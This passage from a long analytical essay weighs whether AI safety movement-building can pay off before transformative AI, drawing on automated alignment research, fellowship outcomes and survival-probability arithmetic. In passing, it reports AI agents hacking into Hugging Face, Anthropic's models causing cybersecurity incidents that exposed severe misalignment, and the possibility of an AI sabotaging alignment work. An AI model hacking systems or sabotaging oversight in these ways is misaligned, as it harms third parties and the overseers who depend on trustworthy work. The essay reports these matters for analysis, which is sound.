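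For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that picked their own.

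The comparison favored the agents, which made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, while the humans submitted their ideas once and could not revise them. Reporting the best of so many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning attempt is. Scoring by geometric mean put the humans at a further disadvantage, because an idea that closed half the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth would score zero. Only the agents could see such a result and repair their methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

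Anthropic's headline comparison for deception also overstates Claude's advantage over the humans. Claude closed 85% of the gap on average and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They do not treat it as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have produced stronger ideas.

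### Which research jobs are most at risk

The study is bad news for anyone training to propose fixes for failures that already have good benchmarks, which is the job the agents did. It is much weaker evidence about the work people did first, which was choosing the ten failures and deciding what would count as fixing them. Those decisions mattered. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, their fixes did not carry over to other tests.

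Some failures have no benchmark because nobody has noticed them yet. After its models' cybersecurity incidents this year, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and it has since added tests for it. Agents could now work on passing those tests, but somebody first had to discover that the tests were needed.

Other research has no clear measure of success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such problems could look compelling while containing errors that both people and AI miss. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned their next system when they hadn't, even if no AI had tried to sabotage the work. This is a reason to want more people who are good at checking research. Someone also has to invent better ways to check, because training more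 people in today's methods won't help much if they all miss the same errors.

Claude has also not fully replaced people inside Anthropic. The company says Claude leads a growing share of its AI research, but as of August it had found no measured area in which Claude was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes full autonomy as an AI identifying a problem, working out what needs doing, then developing, testing and deploying a solution without a person. People remain involved, though sometimes in small numbers. Anthropic's offline monitoring flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Reviewing them still takes people, but not enough to employ a very large movement.

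All of these limits apply to the AI of 2026, but a first-year student who joins a campus group this winter may not be a working researcher until 2030, and she will be competing with the systems that exist then. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that the company's agents outperformed human researchers on an open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. In the August study, Chen and colleagues also gave the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. That is still a striking result for so little time, although the comparison favours Sonnet because it had been optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures.

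AI will probably replace people task by task, starting with work whose results are easy to measure. A programme that teaches people to apply standard fixes therefore has little time before AI can do that work, while one that teaches them to find unknown failures or judge other people's research has longer. Thorsteinson's claim could still come true for graduates of the second kind of programme if they take many years to train.

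Once AI does most of the research, the amount of safety work will depend less on how many people a movement has trained and more on how much computing power companies devote to it. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* noted that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic classed work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Regulators or a company's own staff could push for safety to get a larger share of computing power, so a movement that had produced such people would still have influence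 after its researchers had lost theirs.

### What people who arrive late could still do

The usual reply to the second premise is that plenty of work will remain after AI crosses the threshold. If Ord is right, even a superintelligent system may take years to transform the economy. During those years, governments would need people to oversee AI companies, and those people would need political support.

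Public support might become more valuable. Ord pointed out that by 2035 there could be double-digit unemployment from AI, very strong public feeling about it, and a different range of politically acceptable regulation. A movement that spent nine years building its membership could then find a receptive public, though less so if failed predictions had discredited the movement by then, as Ord fears.

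Politics is slow enough that much political work would still be unfinished when transformative AI arrives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei compared AI and political institutions to Tolkien's hobbits and Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a full day to say hello. He wrote that in only four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If politics takes that much longer to respond, new officials and campaigners will still have laws to pass after transformative AI arrives, but those laws may come too late to serve their purpose.

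The reply assumes that people are still in charge, that governments still answer to the public, and that progress after the threshold is slow enough for newcomers to act. If any of these assumptions fails, a late movement loses most of its value. Political work does have one advantage over research, in that a more capable AI doesn't make it redundant. An AI that understood policy better than any citizen could not cast a citizen's vote. But it could do much of the analysis that junior officials do, leaving fewer posts for recruits.

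A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *S* be the survival probability when a project matures, and *r* the fraction of its value that remains if it is late. The fraction of its value that it keeps in expectation is

*S* + (1 − *S*) × *r*

Suppose a slow project has an even chance of being late, meaning that it pays off only after transformative AI arrives. If it is worthless when late, its expected value is halved, so it must be worth twice as much as a certain near-term project to match it. If it instead keeps a fraction *r* = 0.4 of its value when late, its expected value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of the full amount, and it needs to be worth only about 1.4 times as much. *r* would be 0.4 if, say, there were an 80% chance that people remain in charge, and a late project did half its intended good in that case and none otherwise. *r* is probably much lower for a course in today's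 safety techniques, and it may be higher for an organisation that the public trusts.

### How far a slowdown would move the deadline

People can also try to delay transformative AI. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that it noticeably increased his hope of survival.

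In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) described his plan: independent evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with other governments. He wanted companies to begin voluntarily because passing laws takes time. President Trump rejected new rules, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, while Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

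The pauses that companies made in 2026 were far shorter than a year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Altman as saying that the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, had forced OpenAI to pause training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that the pause on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, lasted a little more than two weeks. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Two weeks is less than 1% of a five-year wait for results, and a pause at one company barely delays transformative AI if its rivals keep going. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic has called for a way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide that other parties could verify.

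Amodei's slowdown of one or two years would let a five-year project mature before transformative AI arrives only if AI would otherwise have arrived in the project's last year or two. For example, a project that starts in January 2027 matures in January 2032. A two-year delay that moves AI's arrival from mid-2030 to mid-2032 gives the project enough time. But if AI would otherwise have arrived at the end of 2028, the same delay moves it only to the end of 2030, a year before the project matures.

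Ord's distribution gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years and 20% within five. If the distribution doesn't already allow for a slowdown, a two-year delay would raise a five-year project's chance of finishing in time from about 80% to 90%. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 or 2028 would see almost no gain from the delay for a five-year project starting now. The delay would give her a better reason to continue slow projects already under way, such as a PhD with two years left or a group whose first recruits are about to graduate, than to start new ones.

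A much longer slowdown would change the choice more. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take "many years", and that a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement because the US lead over China is much shorter. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei, in the November essay Lifland was answering, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The slowdown Lifland wants would give a five-year project ample time to pay off, but nobody deciding how to spend next year can count on it.

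A slowdown might also bring some deadlines forward while pushing others back. If governments negotiate limits on AI in 2027, they will make some of the decisive choices then, and a movement that matures in 2032 will miss them. Human safety researchers could also gain less time than everyone else if companies slow general progress but keep improving their automated safety researchers. Amodei wants developers to spend the extra time on alignment, and Anthropic sees automating alignment research as a way for safety to keep pace.

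## How long movement-building takes to pay off, and how much it returns

The third premise of the argument for near-term work is that movement-building takes years to pay off. That is probably true for an undergraduate who has never heard of AI safety, but in 2026 a large training organisation reported that its best recruits were starting to have an impact within months. Other projects have taken a decade or more and still done far more good than their founders could have done alone. Most of the evidence on both speed and returns comes from the people who run the programmes, and very little of it compares their recruits with similar people who did not take part.

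### From first contact to useful work

A newcomer has to hear about AI safety, train, find a first job and learn to contribute without close supervision, and may then recruit or train others. The steps don't always come in that order. Georgia Tech's organisers, for instance, recruited other students before they had research jobs. Organisations, fields and campaigns go through roughly similar steps.

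| Project | Training or set-up | First job or first results | Independent or lasting contribution | Recruiting or training others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student group, for a new undergraduate | 6 weeks to a year | 3 years or more | 4–6 years | Within a year, as an organiser |
| Short online course | 1–3 months | 6 months to 2 years | 2–4 years | 1–2 years, as a discussion leader |
| Research fellowship | 10 weeks | 3–12 months | 8–20 months | 2–4 years, as a mentor |
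| New organisation | 3–12 months | 1–2 years | 2–3 years | 2–3 years |
| New research field | 2–3 years | 3–5 years | 5–10 years | 5–10 years |
| Public campaign | Weeks to months | Weeks, for press coverage | 2–10 years, for a law | At once, through volunteers |

All of these are rough estimates, with times measured from first contact or from the project's founding. Some outcome data supports the rows for courses and fellowships, but those for new fields and public campaigns are guesses from a handful of cases.

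The figure of three years or more for an undergraduate comes from the University of Chicago organiser. Kairos (2026), which supports student groups and runs SPAR, gives a much shorter estimate. When it started in mid-2024, it thought the most promising people in its programmes would take one to three years to have an impact, and it considered redirecting much of its work in case AI came first. It now estimates five to nine months, so it is expanding its support for student groups. It thinks the main cause is a stronger sense of urgency, with people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety.

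The two estimates are for different groups of people. The Chicago organiser was thinking of first-year students with no research experience, while Kairos was describing perhaps the top tenth of SPAR's participants and the top 30% of those in its student-group programme. I would also expect Kairos's estimate to be low because it leaves out recent recruits who haven't had an impact yet. Anyone who joined nine months ago and has already had an impact must have taken nine months or less, but slower members of the same intake aren't counted. And if Kairos judges promise partly by how fast people move, the people it calls most promising will tend to be fast for that reason.

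Still, the lag has plausibly shortened for some people. Leaving a four-year degree halfway through cuts it by two years, though people who do so may have less to contribute later.

Research fellowships take people who are further along. MATS runs a ten-week fellowship three times a year, with researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere as mentors (MATS, 2026). *Where do MATS alumni go?* (MATS, 2026) analyses a survey from the third quarter of 2025 in which 123 former fellows chose to take part, 106 of whom are included in the breakdown by cohort. About 36% of the 33 respondents from the newest cohort had published something since the programme, compared with about 73% of the 30 from the cohort before, which probably started half a year earlier. That suggests many fellows publish within a year. Larger results take longer, and Ryan Kidd of MATS says that new organisations, senior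 appointments and field-defining research typically come 6 to 18 months after the fellowship.

The survey is less useful on jobs. In one group of 18 respondents, 94% reportedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company, which is possible only if most of them counted one employer as both. The accompanying summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as "50–80%+". MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

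New organisations can also move fast. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute were both founded in 2023, and by 2025 they had roughly 31 and 75 people working on AI safety. Kairos was two years old when it counted the placements it now cites as evidence of its success.

It is hardest to predict when public campaigns will pay off. A protest can make the news the same day without changing the law. Electoral work also varies widely in how long it takes to pay off. Forethought points out that backing a candidate for a state office or a junior national one is worth more if AI research is automated in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027, because the candidate would have time to move up to a more powerful office. Canvassing for someone who already has a good chance of entering a national legislature could pay off within two years.

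### Ord's three successes

Ord's case for slow work draws on three projects he knows first-hand. One is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to help those in the poorest countries. Seventeen years later, it has more than 10,000 members. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says the members together have had thousands of times the impact he would have had by carrying on alone.

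Ord's second case is the field of AI governance. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments are keen to consult or hire them. Most of that growth came after 2022, when only 45 researchers on Google Scholar listed AI governance among their interests. By 2025 more than 300 did, though some of them had probably been doing similar work under another name. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 probably explains much of the timing, but without the earlier work, newcomers would have had far fewer experienced people to learn from.

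The third case is *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on the risks that could destroy humanity's future. He hesitated to write it because he thought advanced AI might come too soon for a book to matter. He is glad he did, since he keeps meeting people working on these risks who say the book inspired them, though readers it didn't inspire have less reason to tell him. The five years he allows for a book cover planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication, and another year or more before it has much effect.

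Someone starting a project today can't judge what to expect from these achievements, because Ord picked them for having worked. Suppose a hundred people each start an organisation. One does a thousand times as much good as its founder could have done alone, and the other ninety-nine do nothing. Anyone who studied only the successful one would expect a thousandfold return, but the average return is tenfold and the typical return is zero.

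A tenfold average would still be excellent, but nobody knows whether the odds of success are one in ten, one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Ord says that slow projects can be extremely valuable for the right people or the right opportunities, and he doesn't claim that his cases are typical. His claim is true, but a would-be founder still has to work out whether it applies to her.

Failed organisations are hard to count because they leave little behind. A web search in 2025 found 70 technical AI safety organisations, of which 68 were still active. That survival rate is implausibly high, probably because many groups that folded after a year have also vanished from the internet.

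Even among the survivors, a few organisations account for most of the growth. The 15 organisations in that list that started in 2024 had a median of about three full-time staff a year later, and two of them, Goodfire and Transluce, employed more than half of the group's total staff. Student groups' results vary just as much. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26, which it calls an outlier year. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, a facilitator at another group thought it unlikely that the group had much effect on people's career plans. A couple of its alumni were interested in applying for fellowships, but the organisers hadn't heard of anyone getting in.

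### How fast the movement has grown

Growth rates for a whole movement are a better guide to the returns on movement-building than famous successes, because they also reflect the projects that failed. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown 10–25% a year. A community doubles in about seven years at 10% and in about three at 25%.

| Annual growth | Size after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
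|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 2.0 times | 3.1 times | 9.3 times |

Compounding adds very little over the first three years at the lower rate, but a great deal over ten years at the higher one. This is why people who think AI may take ten years see much more value in movement-building than people who expect AI within three.

The AI safety field has grown at or above the top of this range. About 400 people worked on it full-time in 2022, and about 1,100 in 2025, including some 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Taken at face value, these totals imply growth of 40% a year. The technical side doubled, which is about 26% a year, compared with a trend of 21% a year since 2010. The non-technical side supposedly grew fivefold, but its growth has been roughly linear since 2010, so its 2022 figure was probably too low. Both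 totals estimate the number of people at organisations known for AI safety. They leave out many academics who do relevant work elsewhere, and probably include some people at broader institutes who spend little time on AI safety.

Forethought warns that over long periods a movement can fizzle out, drift from its values or lose its resources. It thinks forecasters can allow for this by lowering the growth rate they assume. For example, a movement that grows 20% a year but has a 5% chance each year of collapsing has an expected growth rate of 14%. After ten years its expected size is 3.7 times the original, compared with 6.2 times without the risk of collapse. The historical rate needs a correction of this kind because it comes from a movement that survived.

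A movement's growth rate also overstates what recruiters achieve if people are joining for other reasons. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months in 2026. Many applicants to Kairos's programmes said that events such as the release of Claude Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face had sparked their interest. Organisers didn't cause those events, though they did build the programmes people applied to. One more member today will lead to several more in ten years only if members bring in other members.

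### What a multiplier measures

People who favour movement-building often say that it multiplies their impact. A multiplier of 5 means that an hour of organising leads other people to do five hours of equally valuable direct work that would not have happened otherwise. It is especially hard to check whether the work would have happened anyway.

BlueDot Impact began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, and more than 10,000 people have since taken its courses. Its 2022 alignment course accepted 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. Two years later, the organisers traced them through a survey and their online profiles, and found 123 working on AI safety more or less full-time. The course cost £440 a student, or about £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people in the field.

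But 85 of the 105 had already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied. The organisers compared the other 20's applications with their survey answers and credited the course with changing most of their careers. If it changed all 20, the cost rises to about £7,500 a person. That is still cheap if the organisers' judgement is right, but it excludes the cost of any later training. A ten-week MATS fellowship, for example, costs about $30,000 in stipend and computing alone.

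The course may still have helped the other 85 by getting them into the field sooner. Someone who starts six months early and would otherwise have worked for twenty years adds 2.5% to her career. If transformative AI will make her work obsolete in four years, the same six months adds about 14%. Short timelines therefore make it more valuable to speed people up, but less valuable to find new people who need years of training. Kidd says that speeding people up is MATS's main aim.

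### Would they have joined anyway?

AI safety talent programmes have done little to find out what their participants would have done without them. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes. None had published a comparison between its participants and people who hadn't taken part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Any programme that mentioned what would have happened otherwise had only asked its participants.

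MATS was among the most open programmes. In an earlier survey, 46% of its alumni responded, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure combines people who thought the programme might have made a difference with people who thought it probably did. In the same report, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated were the most likely to enter the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it picks people rather than how much it helps them.

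Some headline claims are hard to square with the size of the field. BlueDot has said that a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term. If that applied to everyone who has taken its courses, about 2,500 people would have got such roles, more than twice the number working full-time on AI safety in 2025. Even allowing for the courses on biosecurity and the many people who never finish a course, the claim must either describe a small group of recent graduates or count many jobs outside AI safety.

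Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to better measure a programme's effect on careers. Most programmes score their applicants and reject the majority. Applicants who just missed the cut-off are probably about as able as those who just made it, so any large difference in their later careers is likely to come from the programme. Researchers could check eighteen months later how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety. This is a regression discontinuity design, which economists have used to study research grants and start-up accelerators. Single cohorts are too small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

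Kidd had doubts about a different proposal, to choose among the best applicants by lottery. He said that mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest fellows, that results would come slowly, and that every cohort matters when only a few years are left. Thomas-Walters replied that her design avoids most of these problems because it uses decisions programmes have already made. If anything, a shortage of time makes it more important to learn soon whether tens of millions of dollars are going to the right programmes.

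A more serious objection is that the design compares the wrong people. Someone who has worked with ML4Good, another training programme, expects the best three participants out of fifteen to have more impact than the other twelve combined. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would not show how much the programme helped those three. But Thomas-Walters thinks the best applicants are also the ones who would have succeeded without help, so programmes may make the most difference near the cut-off.

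The disagreement depends on whether programmes change what the best people do, and at least one programme seems to have done so. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo would not exist without the MATS programme. Apollo had about 19 full-time staff by 2025. One such case could outweigh many ordinary placements, but it is also the kind of success that a programme would choose to publicise.

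### Organisers' time and shared credit

A group's organisers could have spent their time on direct work, so those hours count against what the group adds. Suppose ten students each give 500 hours in a year to a group like Georgia Tech's, and the group places 15 people. If a fifth of them would not have entered the field otherwise, as BlueDot's organisers judged for their course, the group has added three people. Together they work about 6,000 hours a year, so they match the organisers' 5,000 hours in ten months. After five years in the field they have worked 30,000 hours, six times what the organisers put in.

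Fifteen placements was an outlier, though. A group that placed five people would add only one, take two and a half years to make up for its organisers' time, and reach a multiplier of 2 after five years. A group that placed nobody would have a multiplier of zero. These calculations assume that an hour of a student's research is worth the same as an hour of a professional's. If the professional's hour is worth twice as much, the multipliers double. The calculations also assume that the new people stay in the field, and most of the return from anyone who leaves after a year is lost.

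Not everyone who stays in AI does safety work. Of 647 former participants in nine leading fellowships, including MATS, roughly 30 had taken jobs at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Anyone who thinks such work makes AI more dangerous should subtract these people from the total rather than just leave them out.

More than one programme can also claim credit for the same person. A student might join a campus group, take BlueDot's course, do a SPAR project and then win a place at MATS, and all four could list her as a success. Such overlap is common, as about a fifth of those 647 people had done at least one other fellowship, not counting courses or student groups. If each programme takes full credit, their combined claims will exceed the number of people in the field. Kairos identified about 80 people who went through its programmes and now work full-time at core AI safety organisations,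 and believes it was the main influence on a very large fraction of them. It has some grounds for this, since many had dealt only with Kairos, but it should share the credit with MATS for anyone who went through both.

### Too few jobs for the people in training

Someone who enters the field only because of a programme still adds little to it if an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled her job. Participants can't tell researchers whether this happened, because only the employer knows who else it could have hired. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that came close to reporting this. It said that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

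The problem is probably getting worse. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. A field of 1,100 people growing by 40% a year would add about 440 jobs. Some fellows already have jobs or will return to their degrees, and new funding may create jobs faster than before, but the gap is very large. This gap also affects how to interpret the benefits that MATS alumni report. They mentioned a stronger CV, professional connections or a reference from a mentor 75 times, and better research skills 32 times. If the number of jobs is fixed, a stronger CV mostly helps one person get a job instead of another.

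Employers may still gain, since a fellowship saves them some of the work of finding and testing candidates. Some kinds of people are still scarce. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that the field has too few senior researchers to supervise juniors. As a result, organisations hire very selectively and turn away promising people. AI is adding to the problem by raising the standard junior researchers have to meet. By April 2026 Kairos thought the biggest gap was in generalists who can start and run projects, and several programmes have since begun training them.

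A ten-week fellowship can turn an able graduate into a junior researcher, but it can't give them the experience to supervise ten others. The quickest movement-building therefore adds junior researchers, the group the field needs least. Producing more supervisors takes years, unless people who are already senior elsewhere can be persuaded to switch. Until there are more supervisors, much of the money spent on training juniors will go towards selecting which of them get the same few jobs.

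## How much to discount a payoff that may come too late

A student group's recruits can do work worth several times the time its organisers spent, but only if they have years to work before transformative AI makes that work useless. The survival probability, which is the chance that this hasn't happened by a given year, determines how much to discount the payoff.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a project does nothing until year *t* and then delivers a benefit worth *V* all at once. If its survival probability is *S*(*t*) and a late benefit is worth nothing, the project's expected value is

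*V* × *S*(*t*)

Work that takes effect immediately has a survival probability of 1, so a slow project must have 1/*S*(*t*) times the benefit to match it. Against near-term work that takes *u* years, this break-even multiplier is *S*(*u*)/*S*(*t*), which is a little lower because the near-term work might also be late. The multiplier is lower still if the slow project keeps some of its value after the deadline.

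The discount depends on which deadline *S*(*t*) describes. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* proposes that people date timelines by "when the most important decisions will get made" instead of by what AI can do. Ord's forecast of transformative AI has a similar purpose. When a reader of the forum version of his Forethought essay objected that the threshold was vague, he replied that he wants to know the date by which people need to have had their impact. A more precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, would need a second forecast to connect it to that date. If a campaign's decisive vote will happen two years before transformative AI arrives, a campaign that takes five years will finish in time only if transformative AI is at least seven years away, so it needs the seven-year discount.

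### Ord's second book

After *The Precipice* came out, Ord thought the critical moment was too close for him to write another book. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. With a five-year lag and a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, *S*(5) is 0.8, so the book keeps 80% of its value and the break-even multiplier is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The book has to do only 25% more good than whatever he could finish immediately. Hardly anyone can estimate a book's benefit to within 25%, so on Ord's odds the risk of lateness should rarely determine whether to write one.

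Someone who expects AI sooner needs a larger multiplier. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the survival probability shrinks by the same proportion every year:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*)

The table compares two rates. A rate of 0.045 fits Ord's 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. A rate of 0.173 gives a median wait of four years, which was Kokotajlo's median in March 2026 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. These are continuous rates, so the chance of arrival in any one year is slightly lower than the rate. Neither man believes the rate is constant, but assuming so makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

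| | Hazard rate 0.045 | Hazard rate 0.173 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in any one year | 4.4% | 15.9% |
| Median wait | 15 years | 4 years |
| Survival probability after 5 years | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Break-even multiplier after 5 years | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| Survival probability after 8 years | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Break-even multiplier after 8 years | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Expected value of a tenfold return after 8 years | 7.0 | 2.5 |

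If the hazard is constant, the break-even multiplier doubles for each median wait before the payoff. Eight years is two median waits at the higher rate, so the multiplier is 4. A book that comes out a year late loses 15.9% of its expected value at the higher rate and 4.4% at the lower one.

### Todd's tenfold return

Todd thought the risk of being late could be offset by a roughly tenfold gain in leverage from investing in career capital (skills, credentials and connections), organisations or movements. By leverage he seems to mean how much a person can achieve, whenever AI arrives. He didn't say how long the tenfold gain takes, but he was writing in April 2025 and defending paths that build influence into the 2030s, so eight years is a reasonable reading.

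A tenfold return after eight years is worth 7.0 times as much as immediate work at the lower hazard rate and 2.5 times as much at the higher one. If the tenfold return is real, Todd's claim holds even for someone with a four-year median. It fails at a constant hazard of about 0.29, or a median of 2.4 years. With a two-year median, the project is worth 0.6 times as much as immediate work.

But Todd said only that a tenfold gain is possible, whereas the calculation should use the average gain across everyone who tries, including those who fail. If a project either achieves a tenfold gain or achieves nothing, it needs a 14% chance of success to break even at the lower rate. At the higher rate it needs a 40% chance, which most founders would struggle to justify.

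Tenfold growth in eight years is also a lot to expect from a movement, since it requires growing 33% a year. At the 10–25% a year that Forethought estimates for effective altruism, a movement would grow between 2.1 and 6 times. At the higher hazard rate, those returns are worth 0.5 and 1.5 in expectation, so waiting isn't worthwhile at 10% growth and only just is at 25%. A career might do better. Someone who spends eight years becoming the official who drafts a country's AI rules could easily have more than ten times a new graduate's influence, but few who try will get the job.

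In his July interview, Ord makes an argument much like Todd's. According to the summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he thinks a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. Even after losing half its value, a tenfold project is worth five times as much as the alternative. The argument is sound, but like Todd's, it needs evidence that tenfold projects are common enough for people to find one.

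By this calculation, a project that will probably fail can still be the better choice. At the higher hazard rate, an eight-year project with a tenfold return will come too late three times out of four, but its expected value is still two and a half times that of immediate work. Ord thinks people avoid such bets because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. He lists choosing the plan with the least regret, instead of the one with the most impact, among the common mistakes in thinking about timelines. He accepts a 1 in 5 chance that he will regret working on his own book.

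### Benefits that arrive along the way

Few projects deliver everything on the last day. For a project that delivers benefits *b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃ and so on in successive years, the expected value is the sum of each year's benefit times the chance that it arrives in time:

*b*₁ × *S*(1) + *b*₂ × *S*(2) + *b*₃ × *S*(3) + …

Elmore accuses people of skipping this calculation when they treat the median date as a cut-off. With a four-year median, their rule gives full credit to a project that finishes a month before the median and none to one that finishes a month after it, even though the projects' chances of finishing in time are 0.51 and 0.49.

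Suppose a protest campaign does one unit of good in its first year, two in its second, and so on up to five in its fifth, for a total of 15. If each year's benefit is counted at the middle of that year, the campaign keeps 59% of its value at the higher hazard rate and 87% at the lower one. Someone with a four-year median who counts only finished projects would value it at zero. Even if all 15 units arrived at the end of the fifth year, the campaign would keep 42% of its value at the higher rate.

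Elmore had a case like this in mind. Some people thought that street protests took too long to build up and that PauseAI should just try to go viral on social media. The calculation also supports her complaint about people who drop a project to spend months looking for a faster one. The next few months are the most likely to fall before the deadline, so they are the worst months to spend searching.

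The same method works for a student group whose organisers spend 5,000 hours and bring either three people or one person into the field for five years each. The table shows the recruits' hours of work as a multiple of the organisers' hours.

| | No discount | Hazard rate 0.045 | Hazard rate 0.173 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds three people, who start after 6 months | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Adds three people, who start after 3 years | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
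| Adds one person, who starts after 3 years | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

At the higher rate, the group that adds one person does less good in expectation than its organisers could have done with the same hours of direct work. But if the recruit stayed until the deadline, however far off, instead of leaving after five years, the 0.8 would become 1.4. An organiser who expects AI in about four years should therefore care a great deal about how quickly recruits start work and whether they stay.

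### When growing a movement beats using it now

A movement can put its members to work on the problem today or have them recruit first and do the direct work later. Suppose its resources are worth *R* and grow at a continuous rate *g*. Using them now yields *R*. After a year they will have grown to *R*e^*g*, but the chance that the deadline has not passed is only e^(−*h*), so the expected value of waiting is

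*R* × e^(*g* − *h*)

This is more than *R* only if the growth rate *g* is greater than the hazard rate *h*, so delaying the direct work by a year in order to grow is worthwhile only in that case.

Annual growth of 10% is equivalent to a continuous rate of 0.095, and 25% to 0.223. Both exceed a hazard rate of 0.045, but only the second exceeds 0.173. The next table shows the expected value of a unit of resources after a period of growth, compared with using it today.

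| Annual growth | Hazard rate | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.045 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 0.045 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 0.173 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.173 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

A fast-growing movement under a short timeline does about as well by waiting as a slow-growing one under a long timeline. People could therefore agree about when AI will arrive and still disagree about whether to build the movement, because they expect it to grow at different rates.

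A 5% annual chance of collapse raises the hazard from 0.173 to 0.224, which is enough to cancel the 0.223 growth rate of a movement that grows 25% a year. Someone with a four-year median timeline therefore needs a movement that grows by more than 25% every year and is very unlikely to collapse.

Many movements don't have to choose between movement-building and near-term work for all of their time, since members who do good research also attract newcomers. The rule applies to the hours and money that could go to either. It is also incomplete, because if rates are constant and waiting a year is worthwhile now, it will be worthwhile every year, and people following the rule would build the movement forever without using it. In practice, growth slows as a movement runs out of people to recruit, and extra resources achieve less and less.

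### Diminishing returns

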